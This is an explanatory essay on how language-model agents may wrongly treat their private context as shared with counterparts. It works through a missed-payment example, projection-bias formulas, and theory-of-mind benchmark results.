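# Unshared context windows and the illusion of transparency in language-model agents

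## What an agent can see and its counterpart cannot

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model uses tools in a loop. The model reads text and writes an instruction, such as a search or a payment order. Software carries out the instruction and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Companies increasingly connect these agents to one another and to people, so one agent may buy from another, bargain with it or share a task with it. Each agent works from its own context window, which is the text it can read when it produces its next output. Its counterpart, the agent or person on the other side, works from different information and normally cannot see that window.

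People tend to overestimate how obvious their knowledge and intentions are to others, a tendency psychologists call the illusion of transparency. If agents make a similar mistake, one may act for a good reason that appears only in its own context window, and the other may see the act as careless or hostile.

### What fills the window and what leaves it

The message that somebody types to an agent is usually a minor part of what the model reads. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, also lists system instructions, tools, external data and the message history. The system instructions, or system prompt, are standing instructions from whoever runs the agent. Tools return data from sources such as databases, files and payment systems. The agent can also save notes outside its context window and retrieve them later. Many models write out private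 reasoning before they reply, and the other side ordinarily receives only the reply. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company's coding agent now saves memories automatically, where users once had to tell it what to keep. A user may therefore not know everything in their own agent's context window, let alone in someone else's.

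An agent's context also changes as it works. When a conversation nears the window's limit, the agent's software can compact it by having the model summarise the history and continue from the summary in a fresh window. In Anthropic's coding agent, the summary keeps decisions and unresolved problems and drops redundant tool outputs. An agent may therefore retain a decision but lose the evidence behind it, which would make the decision hard to explain if someone asked about it later.

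Very little of this reaches anyone else. Anthropic describes sub-agents that, even within a single system, use tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) on a piece of research and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The A2A Protocol, an open standard for communication between independently built agents, is designed to let them exchange information without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards, the protocol defines four things: a card that identifies the agent and its abilities, a task with its state and history, messages, and the artifacts that a task produces. A message can carry free text, so an agent can explain itself, but the format doesn't require it to.

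An agent's private context is whatever is in its window but not in its counterpart's, so it can differ from one counterpart to the next. In the test environment of *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), several agents talk while each follows a policy on what to share. Software broadcasts any message without a named recipient to everyone and delivers a direct message only to the agents on its recipient list. The other agents see no sign of the direct message. An agent in such a group has to track several sets of shared facts at once.

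Researchers can measure how much a visible exchange leaves out, at least in constructed cases. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) tested whether models can detect unspoken disagreement in a friendly conversation. Giving the models either the speakers' private thoughts at each turn or their fixed private context raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, by more than 20 percentage points for all three models compared. With private context, the small model Qwen3-8B outscored every model that had only the public transcript, including much larger ones. Real exchanges have no such annotations, so the result mainly shows that the missing information mattered more than the strength of the model reading the conversation.

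### A missed payment

Suppose agent A buys parts for a manufacturer and agent B handles orders for the supplier. On the day an invoice falls due, a tool that A uses reports a fault in A's payment system. A sensibly pauses the payment but sends B no explanation. A's window contains the fault report that prompted the pause, but B's contains only an unpaid invoice and its due date, so B suspends deliveries. A now sees that the supplier has stopped delivering over a payment that A's record shows as merely on hold.

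Neither agent has lied, and neither has done anything odd given what it could read. The first question is why A didn't tell B about the fault. How likely B should consider a fault, rather than a cash shortage or bad faith, is a separate question. B would probably have kept sending parts if A had written, "fault on our side, payment to follow."

*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026), which brings together research on misunderstanding from nine fields, includes a stylised clinical handover with the same structure. The first clinician has in mind a patient's moderate pain and low red blood cell count, which are signs of internal bleeding, but reports "some abdominal discomfort". The second takes this to mean routine discomfort after surgery. Neither checks, though the second, like B, could have asked. Abbaschian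 counts the missing check as a separate kind of failure, because it lets the misunderstanding stand rather than creating it.

### The human errors

*The illusion of transparency* (Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec, 1998) defines the illusion as people's tendency to overestimate how well others can discern their internal states. In its experiments, liars thought their lies were easier to detect than they were, and people who felt disgust thought it showed more than it did. The paper also uses the idea to explore why people hesitate to intervene in emergencies. It explains the illusion by proposing that people start from their own experience and adjust too little when trying to take another person's view. The curse of knowledge is a related error, the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when judging or acting for someone who knows less. In its best-known demonstration, a 1990 study by Newton,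 people tapped out familiar tunes and greatly overestimated how often listeners would recognise them. The two errors overlap, but the illusion is a mistake about how much of oneself shows, whereas the curse distorts one's estimate of what another person knows or could work out, and can occur when nobody is observing anyone, as when a specialist writes a manual. *The illusion of transparency in negotiations* (Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec, 2003) found that negotiators overestimated how well their partners could discern their preferences, whether they were trying to hide or convey them. A third study ruled out the curse of knowledge as the full explanation.

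In the payment example, A would show the illusion of transparency if it assumed that its actions made its willingness to pay evident. It would show the curse of knowledge if it treated a system fault as the obvious explanation for the missed payment because it knew a fault had occurred. The two errors are less distinct for an agent than for a person, since the agent's plan and the fault report are both text in the same context window.

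Both errors damage what linguists and psychologists call common ground, meaning what two parties know and know that they share. If B had read about the fault on a public status page, both agents would know of it, but it would not be common ground until A knew that B knew. People build common ground in conversation by acknowledging and asking questions. Abbaschian notes that this process can also lead them to accept a mistake as common ground, because they readily take silence for agreement. Engineers are also prone to writing instructions that falsely assume their own agents share their context, which Anthropic warns against.

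### A claim that can be tested

Gilovich and colleagues' account of the illusion of transparency rests on a person's own felt experience. The claim about agents is that an agent acts as if its counterpart had the agent's private context, which can be tested without settling whether a model experiences anything. Verbs such as "assume", "notice" and "judge" here describe only how an agent's output depends on its input.

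Abbaschian supplies a notation that shows where the error sits. A sender produces an expression $X$ according to

$$X \sim p(x \mid M, K_S, c),$$

where $M$ is the meaning to convey, $K_S$ is the sender's working model of what the listener knows, and $c$ is the rest of the situation. If $K_S$ wrongly includes the fault, then silence is a perfectly reasonable output, since there is no point in telling B what B knows. Abbaschian calls this common-ground overestimation. The sender may also have an accurate $K_S$ and fail to use it, which Abbaschian calls perspective-taking failure. Both give the same silence.

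A test must therefore vary only what the counterpart knows. Let $e_0$ be the share of runs in which A mentions the fault when B does not know about it, and $e_1$ the share in which A mentions it when A's context window shows that B has already received the report. An agent that tracks what its counterpart knows has a high $e_0$ and a low $e_1$, while one that acts as if its context were shared stays silent in both conditions. Asking A in a separate run whether B knows about the fault helps distinguish a false model of B from a correct one that A fails to use.

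*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) reports a similar test on a single model playing a fictional character. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. The model can read the Spanish but must answer as a character who doesn't understand it. Each scene has a second version that differs only in the hidden object and its location. To cancel out lucky guesses, Zhang takes the rate at which replies reveal the hidden fact from their own scene and subtracts the rate at which they name the fact from the other version. Across 11 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), the difference was 67 percentage points for speech the character could not understand and 72 for speech it could not hear. When asked in a separate run what the character could perceive, most of these models answered correctly. In scenes where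 they correctly identified that the character could not understand the language, the difference was still 68 points, so the error there came almost entirely from failing to apply that information. Five of six proprietary models rarely made this error.

The experimental design applies to agents better than the numerical results do. Zhang's models had to set aside text in their own input, whereas A has to estimate what is in a context window it has never seen.

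### Other reasons for the same silence

When a message omits a fact the recipient needs and lacks, the cause can't be determined from the omission alone. A may never have noticed the fact. Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the context window fills, and a fault report can sit under thousands of lines of other output. In the payment example, this explanation is weak for the fault itself, because A paused because of it. It is stronger for something else A would need, such as a contract clause that lets B suspend deliveries after one missed payment.

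A may also have noticed the software fault but judged it irrelevant to B, because suppliers have no interest in a customer's software. In that case, A can be entirely right about what B knows. Telling A that B stops deliveries when payments fail without notice makes the fault more relevant without changing what B knows. If A then explains the fault to B, misjudged relevance becomes the more likely cause of its earlier silence. The check is imperfect because the reminder could also prompt A to think about B's position for the first time.

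An agent may also leave something out on purpose. A's operator may forbid it to disclose security problems, and agents in *SOTOPIA-TOM* receive this kind of sharing policy, so an omission can be correct. Abbaschian excludes deception from misunderstanding for a related reason, because a deceiver wants the other side to end up with a false belief. The obvious way to check whether a policy caused an omission is to remove the policy and run the case again. Instructions to withhold can also make models withhold too much. When Zhang had models filter a scene down to what a character could perceive, their use of facts the character was allowed to know fell by 29 points for speech and 41 for private messages.

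Finally, A may have sent the explanation and B may have failed to use it. This possibility is the easiest to rule out when someone keeps a message log, which shows whether A sent the explanation, and the hardest when each company sees only its own side. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates such failures of *utilization* from failures of *selection*, in which the sender does not identify and transmit the relevant evidence, and failures of *sufficiency*, in which the communication format cannot carry the information needed. A payment form with fields only for an amount and a date would be insufficient, however well A understood B's position. The illusion of transparency would show up as a failure of selection, but so would inattention and misjudged relevance, so a study that reports only that agents did not pass on what they knew does not identify which of these was the cause.

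The opposite error is to explain what the other side already has. In the notation above it appears as a high $e_1$, and an agent that recited its whole window to everyone would get full marks on a test that counted only omissions. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) gave two copies of a model the same set of stories, told them who else knew the stories, and had them give clues to picture cards in a game against two models without that background. Many clues referred to a shared story but were still plain enough for the outsiders to recognise the card. When nobody told the copies that they shared the stories, their reasoning showed little sign that they had worked it out. Such redundancy adds a few words between partners, but with a rival it reveals what the common ground would have kept hidden. For example, a buyer that tells every supplier about every fault in its payment system may soon have to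 pay in advance.

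## Why a model might assume its context is shared, and what would follow

In the payment example, agent A paused a payment because of a software fault and didn't mention the fault to agent B. A may have left it out because it acted as if B had read the fault report too. Developers don't set out to build this behavior into models, so any reason to expect it has to come from how models process text or what they learn in training.

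### Reasons to expect the error

A language model generates text one token at a time, computing probabilities for each next token from everything in its context window. The surrounding software usually marks which parts of the window came from the operator, the user or a tool, but not who else can read them. Suppose the window contains a fault report and an email from B, who hasn't seen the report. The model uses both texts in the same way, and the fact that B hasn't seen the report affects the output only if the text states it or the model infers it.

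This shows that the error is possible, but not that it is likely. A model could learn to infer who can read what, as people do, and the architecture only implies that it must do so from the text. Zhang's role-play experiments are consistent with this. Adding a sentence saying that the character doesn't speak the language cut the open-weight models' use of foreign speech by 33 percentage points, although six of the 11 still used it at rates 39 to 69 points above guessing. Changing only the layout of the scene's data in the input raised Gemma-4-31B's use of speech the character couldn't hear from 0 to 62 points. Formatting would not have this effect if the error were built into the model.

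A second argument is that much of the text models learn from is written by a single author who knows all sides. A novelist knows what every character knows, and the reader knows most of it too. Once the narration has explained why a merchant is holding back a payment, the merchant's letter to the supplier needn't repeat the reason. A model could learn from many such passages that a fact stated earlier in a document doesn't need restating, and in A's position it would then leave the fact out of its message to B. Fiction also contains many characters who don't know what others know, and a model could learn from those as well. Real letters and forum threads have several authors, but they leave out most of what each author privately knew. Neither kind of text offers many examples of A's situation, where a page of private information comes before a message to someone who hasn't read it.

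Zhang tested part of this argument by having models write a character's line as the author of the scene instead of speaking as the character. The models used the hidden facts nearly as often. This could mean that a model takes the author's position even when told to play a character. It could also mean that a model uses whatever its input contains, regardless of instructions, so the result doesn't establish authorship as the cause. The experiment also measured characters revealing facts they couldn't know, whereas A's mistake is leaving a fact out.

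The remaining explanation is that models learn from human writing, and people overestimate what their readers know. Madarász (2012), in *Information Projection*, gives the example of software manuals that are too hard for the people who use them. He also retells a story about Microsoft: when usability staff reported that six out of ten people couldn't work a feature, developers would reply, "Where'd you find six dumb people?" A model trained on writing like this may make the same mistake. But editors have corrected a good deal of published text, and the web also includes confused readers' questions and the answers they got. How much of the human bias remains in a model's messages is an empirical question, and Zhang's experiments don't separate its effect from those of the other two explanations.

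### Reasons to doubt it

After a model has learned from raw text, developers train it further on graded answers. An answer that omits something the reader needs should tend to score badly, so this training should push models towards spelling things out. The behaviour of the players in *Beneath the Surface*, whose clues often stayed plain enough for outsiders, fits this argument. But a grader normally reads the same prompt as the model, so a message that would baffle B makes perfect sense to a grader who has just read the fault report. Grading of this kind rewards being explicit enough for a reader who shares the context, which B does not. Training several agents together on a task could push models to write for readers who lack the context, at least where an omission makes the task fail.

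The better-tested objection is that models can often state who knows what. Each of the six proprietary models in Zhang's tests correctly reported what a character could perceive in at least 96% of scenes. If A can say, when asked, that B has not seen the fault report, it is hard to argue that A believes B has seen it.

As the open-weight models showed, though, a model can give the right answer and still not act on it. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) includes a version of its task that gives the model a list of what each player knows. The list helped the more capable models choose the right action. Six of the seven weakest models showed no consistent improvement, although all seven answered a simple factual check correctly on at least 175 of 180 trials. Extra reasoning may help some models act on what they know. Claude Sonnet 5.5's use of foreign speech in Zhang's scenes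 fell from 26 points to 3 when it ran with high instead of low reasoning effort, but letting models think first rarely helped.

Some players in *Beneath the Surface* failed to notice that they shared stories. This is weak evidence that models don't assume by default that their context is shared. We might expect a model that made this assumption to say so, but an assumption can shape a message without appearing in the reasoning.

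The tests so far support the idea that models, at least the weaker ones, fail to use information they can correctly state. They give much less support to the idea that a model holds a false belief about its counterpart. This matters for the remedy because telling A that B hasn't seen the report would correct a false belief, but may do little for an agent that can already state that fact.

### Common-ground overestimation

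A false belief of this kind falls under what Abbaschian calls Common-Ground Overestimation. This category covers any knowledge, beliefs, assumptions or background information that a party wrongly treats as shared, including both the curse of knowledge and the illusion of transparency. When one particular word conveys the assumption, as "stop" does in "Why did you stop sending the report?", the taxonomy's coding manual assigns the case to a separate category, Presupposition Mismatch.

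Abbaschian rates the support for Common-Ground Overestimation as high because it comes from five research fields, including psycholinguistics, behavioural economics and an ethnography of repair technicians. The rating measures how widely the idea recurs, not how often the error happens or how much damage it does. As Abbaschian acknowledges, the evidence comes entirely from people, and the points about AI are implications of the taxonomy rather than findings about deployed systems. The closest evidence on machines is a 2016 experiment by Corti and Gillespie, in which people were less likely to try to clear up a misunderstanding when they knew that an artificial agent had produced the words. The result concerns the people rather than the agents, and it suggests that a person in B's place might be slower to ask A what had happened.

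The taxonomy's worked cases don't fill the gap. Only one of the nine, the stylised clinical handover, has Common-Ground Overestimation as its main cause, and a single author coded them all. The paper opens with an invented scenario in which a head of state gives an AI assistant an ambiguous instruction about the armed forces. A ministry's assistant reads the resulting letter as an order, and a minister then takes the lack of hedging in that assistant's summary as a sign of urgency. The scenario is useful mainly for showing how a small gap in shared context could pass from one person or assistant to the next with nobody in a position to notice it.

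### The projection formula

Economists have tried to put a number on the error. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, asked 51 business students to predict the 1980 earnings of eight companies from investment reports. A second group received the same reports with the actual earnings filled in, and traded assets that paid out whatever the first group had predicted on average. These traders did best by ignoring the figure they had just learned, and they didn't manage it. Prices settled between the first group's predictions and the true earnings. If $I_1$ is what the informed trader knows and $I_0$ is what the first group knew, the paper's model of the trader's estimate of the first group's forecast of earnings $X$ is

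$$w\,E(X \mid I_1) + (1-w)\,E(X \mid I_0),$$

where $w=0$ means no bias and $w=1$ means treating the others as fully informed. Other students made the same estimates outside a market, and telling them the right answer after each guess didn't reduce their bias. Trading cut it by about half.

Madarász moved the error from the forecast to the distribution of knowledge. If a counterpart knows some fact with probability $q$, a sender who also knows it believes the probability to be

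$$\hat{q} = q + a(1-q),$$

where $a$ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (certainty that the other side knows). The bias applies only to facts the sender has. It can differ from one fact to another, and it applies to a person's own past and future selves as well as to other people. That last feature has an obvious counterpart in agents that write notes or summaries for themselves to read in a fresh context window, since the agent that reads the note will lack whatever the writer left out as obvious. The two economic models are similar, but Madarász shows that they generally conflict. Under his, the biased party always overestimates how well the other can do, which a forecast pulled towards one's own doesn't guarantee.

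Human experiments give a rough idea of how big $a$ can be. In Newton's tapping study, which Madarász reviews, listeners identified 2.5% of the songs, while tappers expected about 50%. If recognising a song counts as having the tapper's information, the formula gives $a \approx 0.49$. In another study, people who had paid to learn the difference between two pictures estimated that 55% of uninformed people would spot it. The true figure was 20%, which gives $a \approx 0.44$. None of this work provides an equivalent figure for language-model agents, because Zhang measured what characters revealed rather than a model's estimate of what somebody else knows.

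### Deciding whether to tell

Suppose the chance that B already knows about the fault is $q=0.1$, and that A projects heavily, with $a=0.9$. Telling B costs A 2 units, perhaps because it means admitting a weakness in A's payment system. If B stays ignorant, A loses 10. A's belief that B knows is

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.91.$$

A therefore expects to lose $0.09 \times 10 = 0.9$ by staying silent, which is less than it would lose by telling, so it says nothing. The true expected loss from silence is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. A weighed the options correctly given its belief.

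Projection multiplies the perceived chance that B is ignorant by $(1-a)$. In this example A stays silent only if $a$ is above about 0.78, well beyond the human figures. With $a=0.49$, A expects to lose about 4.6 by staying silent, so it sends the message. Projection at that level would still cause mistakes when the stakes are lower. If telling B means a loss of 2, A should do it whenever B's ignorance would mean a loss of more than about 2.2, but it wouldn't do so until that loss reached about 4.4. An agent with a moderate bias would pass on the obviously important facts and leave out moderately important ones, and those omissions may be harder to notice in testing.

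A biased sender can also send something useless. In Madarász's model of communication, an expert can stay silent, give a rough plain description, or send a technical term that means nothing to a listener who doesn't know the field. Suppose listeners find the right answer 60% of the time with the plain description and 50% of the time, by guessing, with silence or the term. An expert with $a=0.6$ estimates the chances of success at 68% for silence, 74% for the plain description and 80% for the term. The expert therefore picks the term, provided it costs less than the perceived gain. In this example, any $a$ above 0.25 (and below 1) makes the term look better than the plain description. A would make the same mistake by sending B the error code from its own payment software. Requiring A to send a message with every late payment wouldn't prevent this. Madarász finds that forbidding silence can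 backfire with a strongly biased expert, who then thinks even less of the listener for failing to understand.

### Reading the reply

B has heard nothing about the fault and suspends deliveries, and A has to decide what to infer about B. Suppose A starts with a 0.2 probability that B is hostile, meaning that B wants to pressure or harm A. A hostile B suspends deliveries with probability 0.8. A benign B that knows about the fault suspends with probability 0.1, since it expects the money to arrive. A benign B that doesn't know about the fault sees only an unpaid invoice and suspends with probability 0.6.

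If A assumes that B knew, its belief that B is hostile becomes

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 0.67.$$

If A recognises that B didn't know, the 0.1 becomes 0.6 and the probability of hostility is 0.25. The same act by the same supplier therefore either barely changes A's mild suspicion or leads A to think hostility twice as likely as not, depending on whether A assumes B knew.

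The mistake comes from A's idea of what a benign supplier would do, not from its initial suspicion, which is 0.2 in both cases. The result looks like what Abbaschian calls Attributional Distortion, the habit of explaining behaviour by character while neglecting circumstances. He models it as a bias either in the prior or in the judgement of how well the evidence fits each explanation. Instructing A to give its suppliers the benefit of the doubt would lower its prior, but that wouldn't be enough. If A started at 0.1, its suspicion would still reach 0.47.

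A also misreads good behaviour. If B keeps delivering, an A that assumes B knew lowers its suspicion to 0.05, when the correct figure is 0.11. The two errors don't cancel out. Averaged over what an uninformed B would actually do, A's belief that B is hostile ends up at 0.45, when a correct reasoner's would average 0.2. Madarász derives the same pattern from a dinner party where the host has only a vague idea of whether the guest prefers fish or meat, but the guest, who projects fully, thinks the host knows. The guest puts the probability that the host is kind at 2/3 instead of 4/7 after being served the right dish, and at 0 instead of 2/5 after the wrong one. On average, this probability falls from 1/2 to 7/18.

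### The second round

Suppose A cancels its next order whenever it thinks B is more likely hostile than not. It would cancel at a probability of 0.67 but keep the order at 0.25, and in the second case the dispute may well end when the payment arrives.

B has private context too. Perhaps its credit software automatically suspends deliveries whenever an invoice goes unpaid, and B assumes A knows this. A's cancelled order then looks to B like retaliation for a routine step. If B reasons with the same numbers as A, it puts the probability that A is hostile at 0.67 and refuses to resume deliveries. A treats the refusal as a second piece of evidence and raises its probability that B is hostile to 0.94. Each agent's action has reinforced the other's mistake, and each could justify its decision from its own records.

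How much A's belief changes depends on how sure A was that B knew about the fault. The table assumes that B's two decisions are independent given its attitude and knowledge.

| A's initial belief that B knew of the fault | Belief that B is hostile after one suspension | After a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (full projection) | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 0.91 ($q=0.1$, $a=0.9$) | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 (no projection) | 0.27 | 0.33 |
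| 0 (A sees that B didn't know) | 0.25 | 0.31 |

The 0.91 row is the more realistic version of the error, and it includes a partial correction. If A leaves some room for B's ignorance, it learns from the suspensions that a benign B was probably uninformed. The probability that B didn't know, given that it is benign, rises from 9% to 37% and then to 78%, but by then A has cancelled the order. Under full projection, A never considers that B might not have known, however many times B acts.

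Madarász's *Projection Equilibrium* extends the idea to games in which several parties project at once, with a similar result. In the model, people deciding whether to invest together mistake one another's uncertainty for opposed preferences, and nobody invests even when everyone would prefer that they all did. This is a theorem about biased players, and it doesn't show that language-model agents have the same bias. Crisis simulations are a better test of whether those agents escalate.

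### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation's largest omission is that A can ask B for an explanation. If A asked why B had stopped delivering, B would probably say that an invoice was overdue, and A would then see that B didn't know about the fault. The calculation assumes that neither agent asks or explains, so it describes how bad things can get without repair, but not how often agents would let that happen. An agent that fully projects has less reason to ask, because it thinks it already knows why B acted, but asking once is usually worthwhile even when the other agent looks hostile.

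The probabilities are also illustrative, and some of the conclusions depend on them. If benign suppliers who know about a fault suspended deliveries half the time, projection would raise A's belief only to 0.29. The error is serious only when knowing the missing fact would have greatly changed what a well-meaning counterpart did. The second round may also exaggerate the effect, since a refusal to resume deliveries could be part of the same decision, and A would be wrong to count it twice.

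There is also little reason to think that a model has a stable $a$ or updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. If changing the layout can take a model from never using a hidden fact to using it most of the time, its projection might vary as much between two tools that report the same fault in different formats. An agent that fails to use a correct belief would answer 0.1 when asked how likely B is to know, then write to B as if the answer were 0.91. The formula would predict the agent's messages quite well but misdescribe why it sent them.

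Finally, the calculation assumes that A can find out whether B knew about the fault, but a rival has a reason to fake ignorance. If B did know and suspended deliveries anyway, the correct belief is 0.67, but an A that believes B didn't know stays at 0.25. An agent trained always to assume that its counterpart hasn't heard would be easy to exploit.

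## Tests of whether a model keeps track of who knows what

Before agent A can allow for what agent B knows, it has to work out what B has seen. Psychologists count this as part of theory of mind, the ability to represent what others know, believe and intend. They often test it in children with a false-belief story. A character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and someone else moves it. The child then says where the first character will look for it. Language models were soon able to answer such questions, but the stories are famous, and the models' training data probably included them with their answers.

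### Questions about stories and conversations

*FANTOM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) replaced the famous stories with 256 new small-talk conversations in which people leave and come back. In one, Kailey goes to get a coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. The model reads the whole conversation, including the part Kailey missed, and answers several questions that all depend on who heard Linda say this, such as what breed Kailey thinks the dog is, who could name the breed, and whether Sally knows it.

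Graduate students got every question about a given fact right 87.5% of the time. GPT-4, prompted to think step by step, managed 26.6% in June 2023 and 14.8% when Kim and colleagues ran it again in October. The all-or-nothing scoring makes the gap look wider than it would on single questions. When GPT-4 was given the fact and only had to say whether a particular person knew it, its F1 score was around 90. When asked to list everyone who knew a fact, models more often included someone who had missed it than left out someone who had heard it, as information projection predicts. Thinking step by step reduced these wrong inclusions, but for most models it increased wrong omissions.

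In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) looked for where the reasoning fails. They labelled each line of the FANTOM conversations with the people who had perceived it, and did the same for ToMi, an older set of stories about objects moved between containers. Eight models reproduced the labels with an average accuracy of 78% on ToMi and 93% on FANTOM. The researchers then gave the models the correct labels and asked what the characters believed. In a third condition, they deleted every line that the character had not perceived. The table shows, for five of the models, the percentage of ToMi questions about false beliefs answered correctly.

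| Model | Story only | Every line labelled with who perceived it | Only the lines the character perceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78 | 72 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 86 | 99 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 28 | 38 | 99 |
| Llama-3 70B | 80 | 32 | 98 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60 | 61 | 97 |

The labels contained everything the models needed, but they substantially helped only Claude 3 Sonnet. Llama-3 did much worse with them, perhaps because the format confused it. Deleting the lines the character had not seen solved the problem almost completely because it removed the need for perspective-taking. A model that reads only what the character saw can answer from its own input. Jung and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble suppressing information irrelevant to the character's view. Deletion worked less well on the conversations. When models produced their own labels and software deleted lines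 accordingly, GPT-4o's all-correct score on false beliefs rose from 2% to 57%, but Claude 3 Sonnet's reached only 7%.

### How newer models do

Models released since then have nearly mastered the textbook tests. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave false-belief stories to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. Grok 3 mini made the only error, merging what two characters knew. An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a task psychologists designed to detect the curse of knowledge. Somebody moves an object, and participants estimate how likely its owner is to look in each of several containers. GPT-5 gave almost 100% probability to the container where the owner had left the object and none to its true location, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. GPT-4o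 was erratic, but its errors didn't fit the curse either, because it gave the owner's container 43% when it hadn't learned where the object went and about 77% when it had.

These results come from short stories with one or two hidden facts, and models still struggle with harder material. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek R1 scored between 38% and 62% on three all-correct measures from FANTOM. In *OmniToM* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled characters' beliefs correctly about 92% of the time on 21 human-annotated stories. Listing those beliefs in the first place was much harder, and Gemini's F1 score was only 65.

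In some of the remaining errors, the model gives a character too little knowledge rather than too much. De Haan and colleagues wrote altered stories that models couldn't have seen in training. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin then moves it to a suitcase. Because the flower had been on the chest rather than inside it, Adu would presumably notice on walking in that it had gone. Claude identified the story as "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest, apparently because the story resembled a familiar one.

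Researchers disagree about how much extended reasoning helps. Claude did better on the altered stories with reasoning than without, and de Haan and colleagues attribute such gains to more reliable use of abilities the model already had. According to *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally do no better than their non-reasoning counterparts on theory-of-mind tasks, and making OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reason for longer lowered their scores. A moderate amount of reasoning seems to help, at least on these tasks, but more can lower performance.

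A larger problem for anyone interested in agents is that a question like "Does Kailey know the breed?" reveals to the model that Kailey's knowledge matters. When A writes to a supplier, nobody asks A what the supplier knows.

### Tell, ask or pass

Christopher Ackerman's *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (March 2026) replaced the questions with moves in a game. The model plays A, who is teamed with B against C and D. It reads a description of people entering and leaving a room and moving objects between containers. Players outside the room can see who enters and leaves but not what happens inside. The game then announces which player it will ask about which container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the player answers, the model can tell a player what a container holds, ask a player what it holds, or pass. Telling and asking each carry a half-point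 penalty, and passing carries none.

Suppose B sees a ball go into the box, then leaves. C moves the ball to the bag and puts a banana in the box, and B must next say what the box contains. The model should pay to tell B. If nobody had touched the box after B left, B would answer correctly anyway, and the model should pass. In a third type of scenario, the model itself lacks information. It sees an apple go into the box, then leaves while the others stay, and must next say what the box contains. It should ask B, who would have seen any change.

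Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 and ten people recruited through Slack channels on AI alignment. The people did well on every type of scenario. A player that always chose the same action would score 50%. The table gives average scores, in percent, for seven of the stronger models answering immediately, without writing out any reasoning. The middle column gives scores for a version that replaced the story with a list of what each player knew. The last column gives scores for six of the seven models, which read the original story and answered a one-word question about it.

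| What the model has to track | Choosing a move | Choosing a move from a list of who knows what | Answering a direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether B knows what is in the container | 89 | 98 | 95 |
| Whether B, who has left, still has the right answer | 64 | 97 | 99.7 (naming B's false belief) |
| Whether the model itself knows | 53 | 92 | 62 |

The first row shows that these models can usually act on another player's knowledge. Ackerman dates this ability to GPT-5 and later, and writes that older models without reasoning did no better than chance. His own results for individual models don't quite support that, since GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 90% on this task. In the second row, only GPT-5.2-chat did much better than chance, scoring 98%. The others scored between 53% and 63%, although nearly all of them could name B's false belief when asked.

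The mistakes in the second row were mostly unnecessary messages. In the earlier notation, $e_0$ and $e_1$ are the rates at which a model speaks up when the other side lacks the fact and when it already has it. With equal numbers of both cases, the score is

$$\frac{e_0 + (1 - e_1)}{2}.$$

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%. If it always told B when B was wrong ($e_0 = 1$), then $e_1$ must have been 0.8, meaning it paid to tell B the answer in four out of five cases where B already had it. When the same model could reason first, its reasoning in one such scenario included the fact that B had seen the orange go into the bag, and it passed.

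This is evidence against the idea that models generally treat their own context as shared, because a model that did so would keep quiet when B needed the information. But the game makes omission unlikely, because it identifies the player who is about to need the fact and allows only three moves, one of which is telling. An agent with a fault report, forty other tool outputs and an overdue invoice gets no such cue. One of the weaker models, GPT-4o Mini, also fits the projection account very well. It answered only 16% of the questions about B's false belief correctly, and in every error it gave the container's real contents.

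The third row shows a different weakness, as five of the seven models scored exactly 50% on their own ignorance, the score they would get by making the same move every time. Ackerman gives an example in which GPT-5, without reasoning, passes when it should ask. Reasoning removes much of the problem, and several recent models then reach the human level. In one of the remaining failures, DeepSeek-R1 treats the story as a complete record of what happened. It reasons that there was no change after it left the room because the story mentions none, even though the rules say that players don't hear about events they can't see.

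For agents, this may matter as much as the illusion of transparency. If B in the payment example treats its context window as a complete record of what happened, it has no reason to ask A whether something went wrong. B can make this mistake without any false belief about what A knows, just by overlooking that things happen outside its context window. A could make the same mistake about B's credit software.

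Longer stories didn't lower the scores of models that answered at once if the extra events were irrelevant, but scores fell when those events repeatedly changed what a player knew or believed. Ackerman takes this as a sign that the better models really were tracking the players' states. It also suggests that scores on five-line scenarios may overstate how well a model can follow several counterparts through a long working session.

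### Speaking as someone who didn't hear

Zhang's October 2026 role-play study removes the cue about who needs to know. Games and simulations often keep a record of who is present, who can hear whom and which languages each character knows, and pass all of it to the model that speaks for one character. Zhang wrote 480 scenes of this kind. In 288, somebody speaks in a language the character doesn't know or out of the character's hearing. The other 192 add actions the character can't see and private messages the character can't read.

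In one scene, Alex says that the glove is in the church, and in its twin, Alex says that the broom is in the stairwell. A companion then asks the character about it. The score described earlier, which Zhang calls net use, is the rate at which replies name their own scene's hidden fact minus the rate at which they name the twin's.

Two checks supported the measure. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise of the same form, only 0.3% of replies hit the target. Human annotators agreed with the automatic scorer on 773 of 782 replies.

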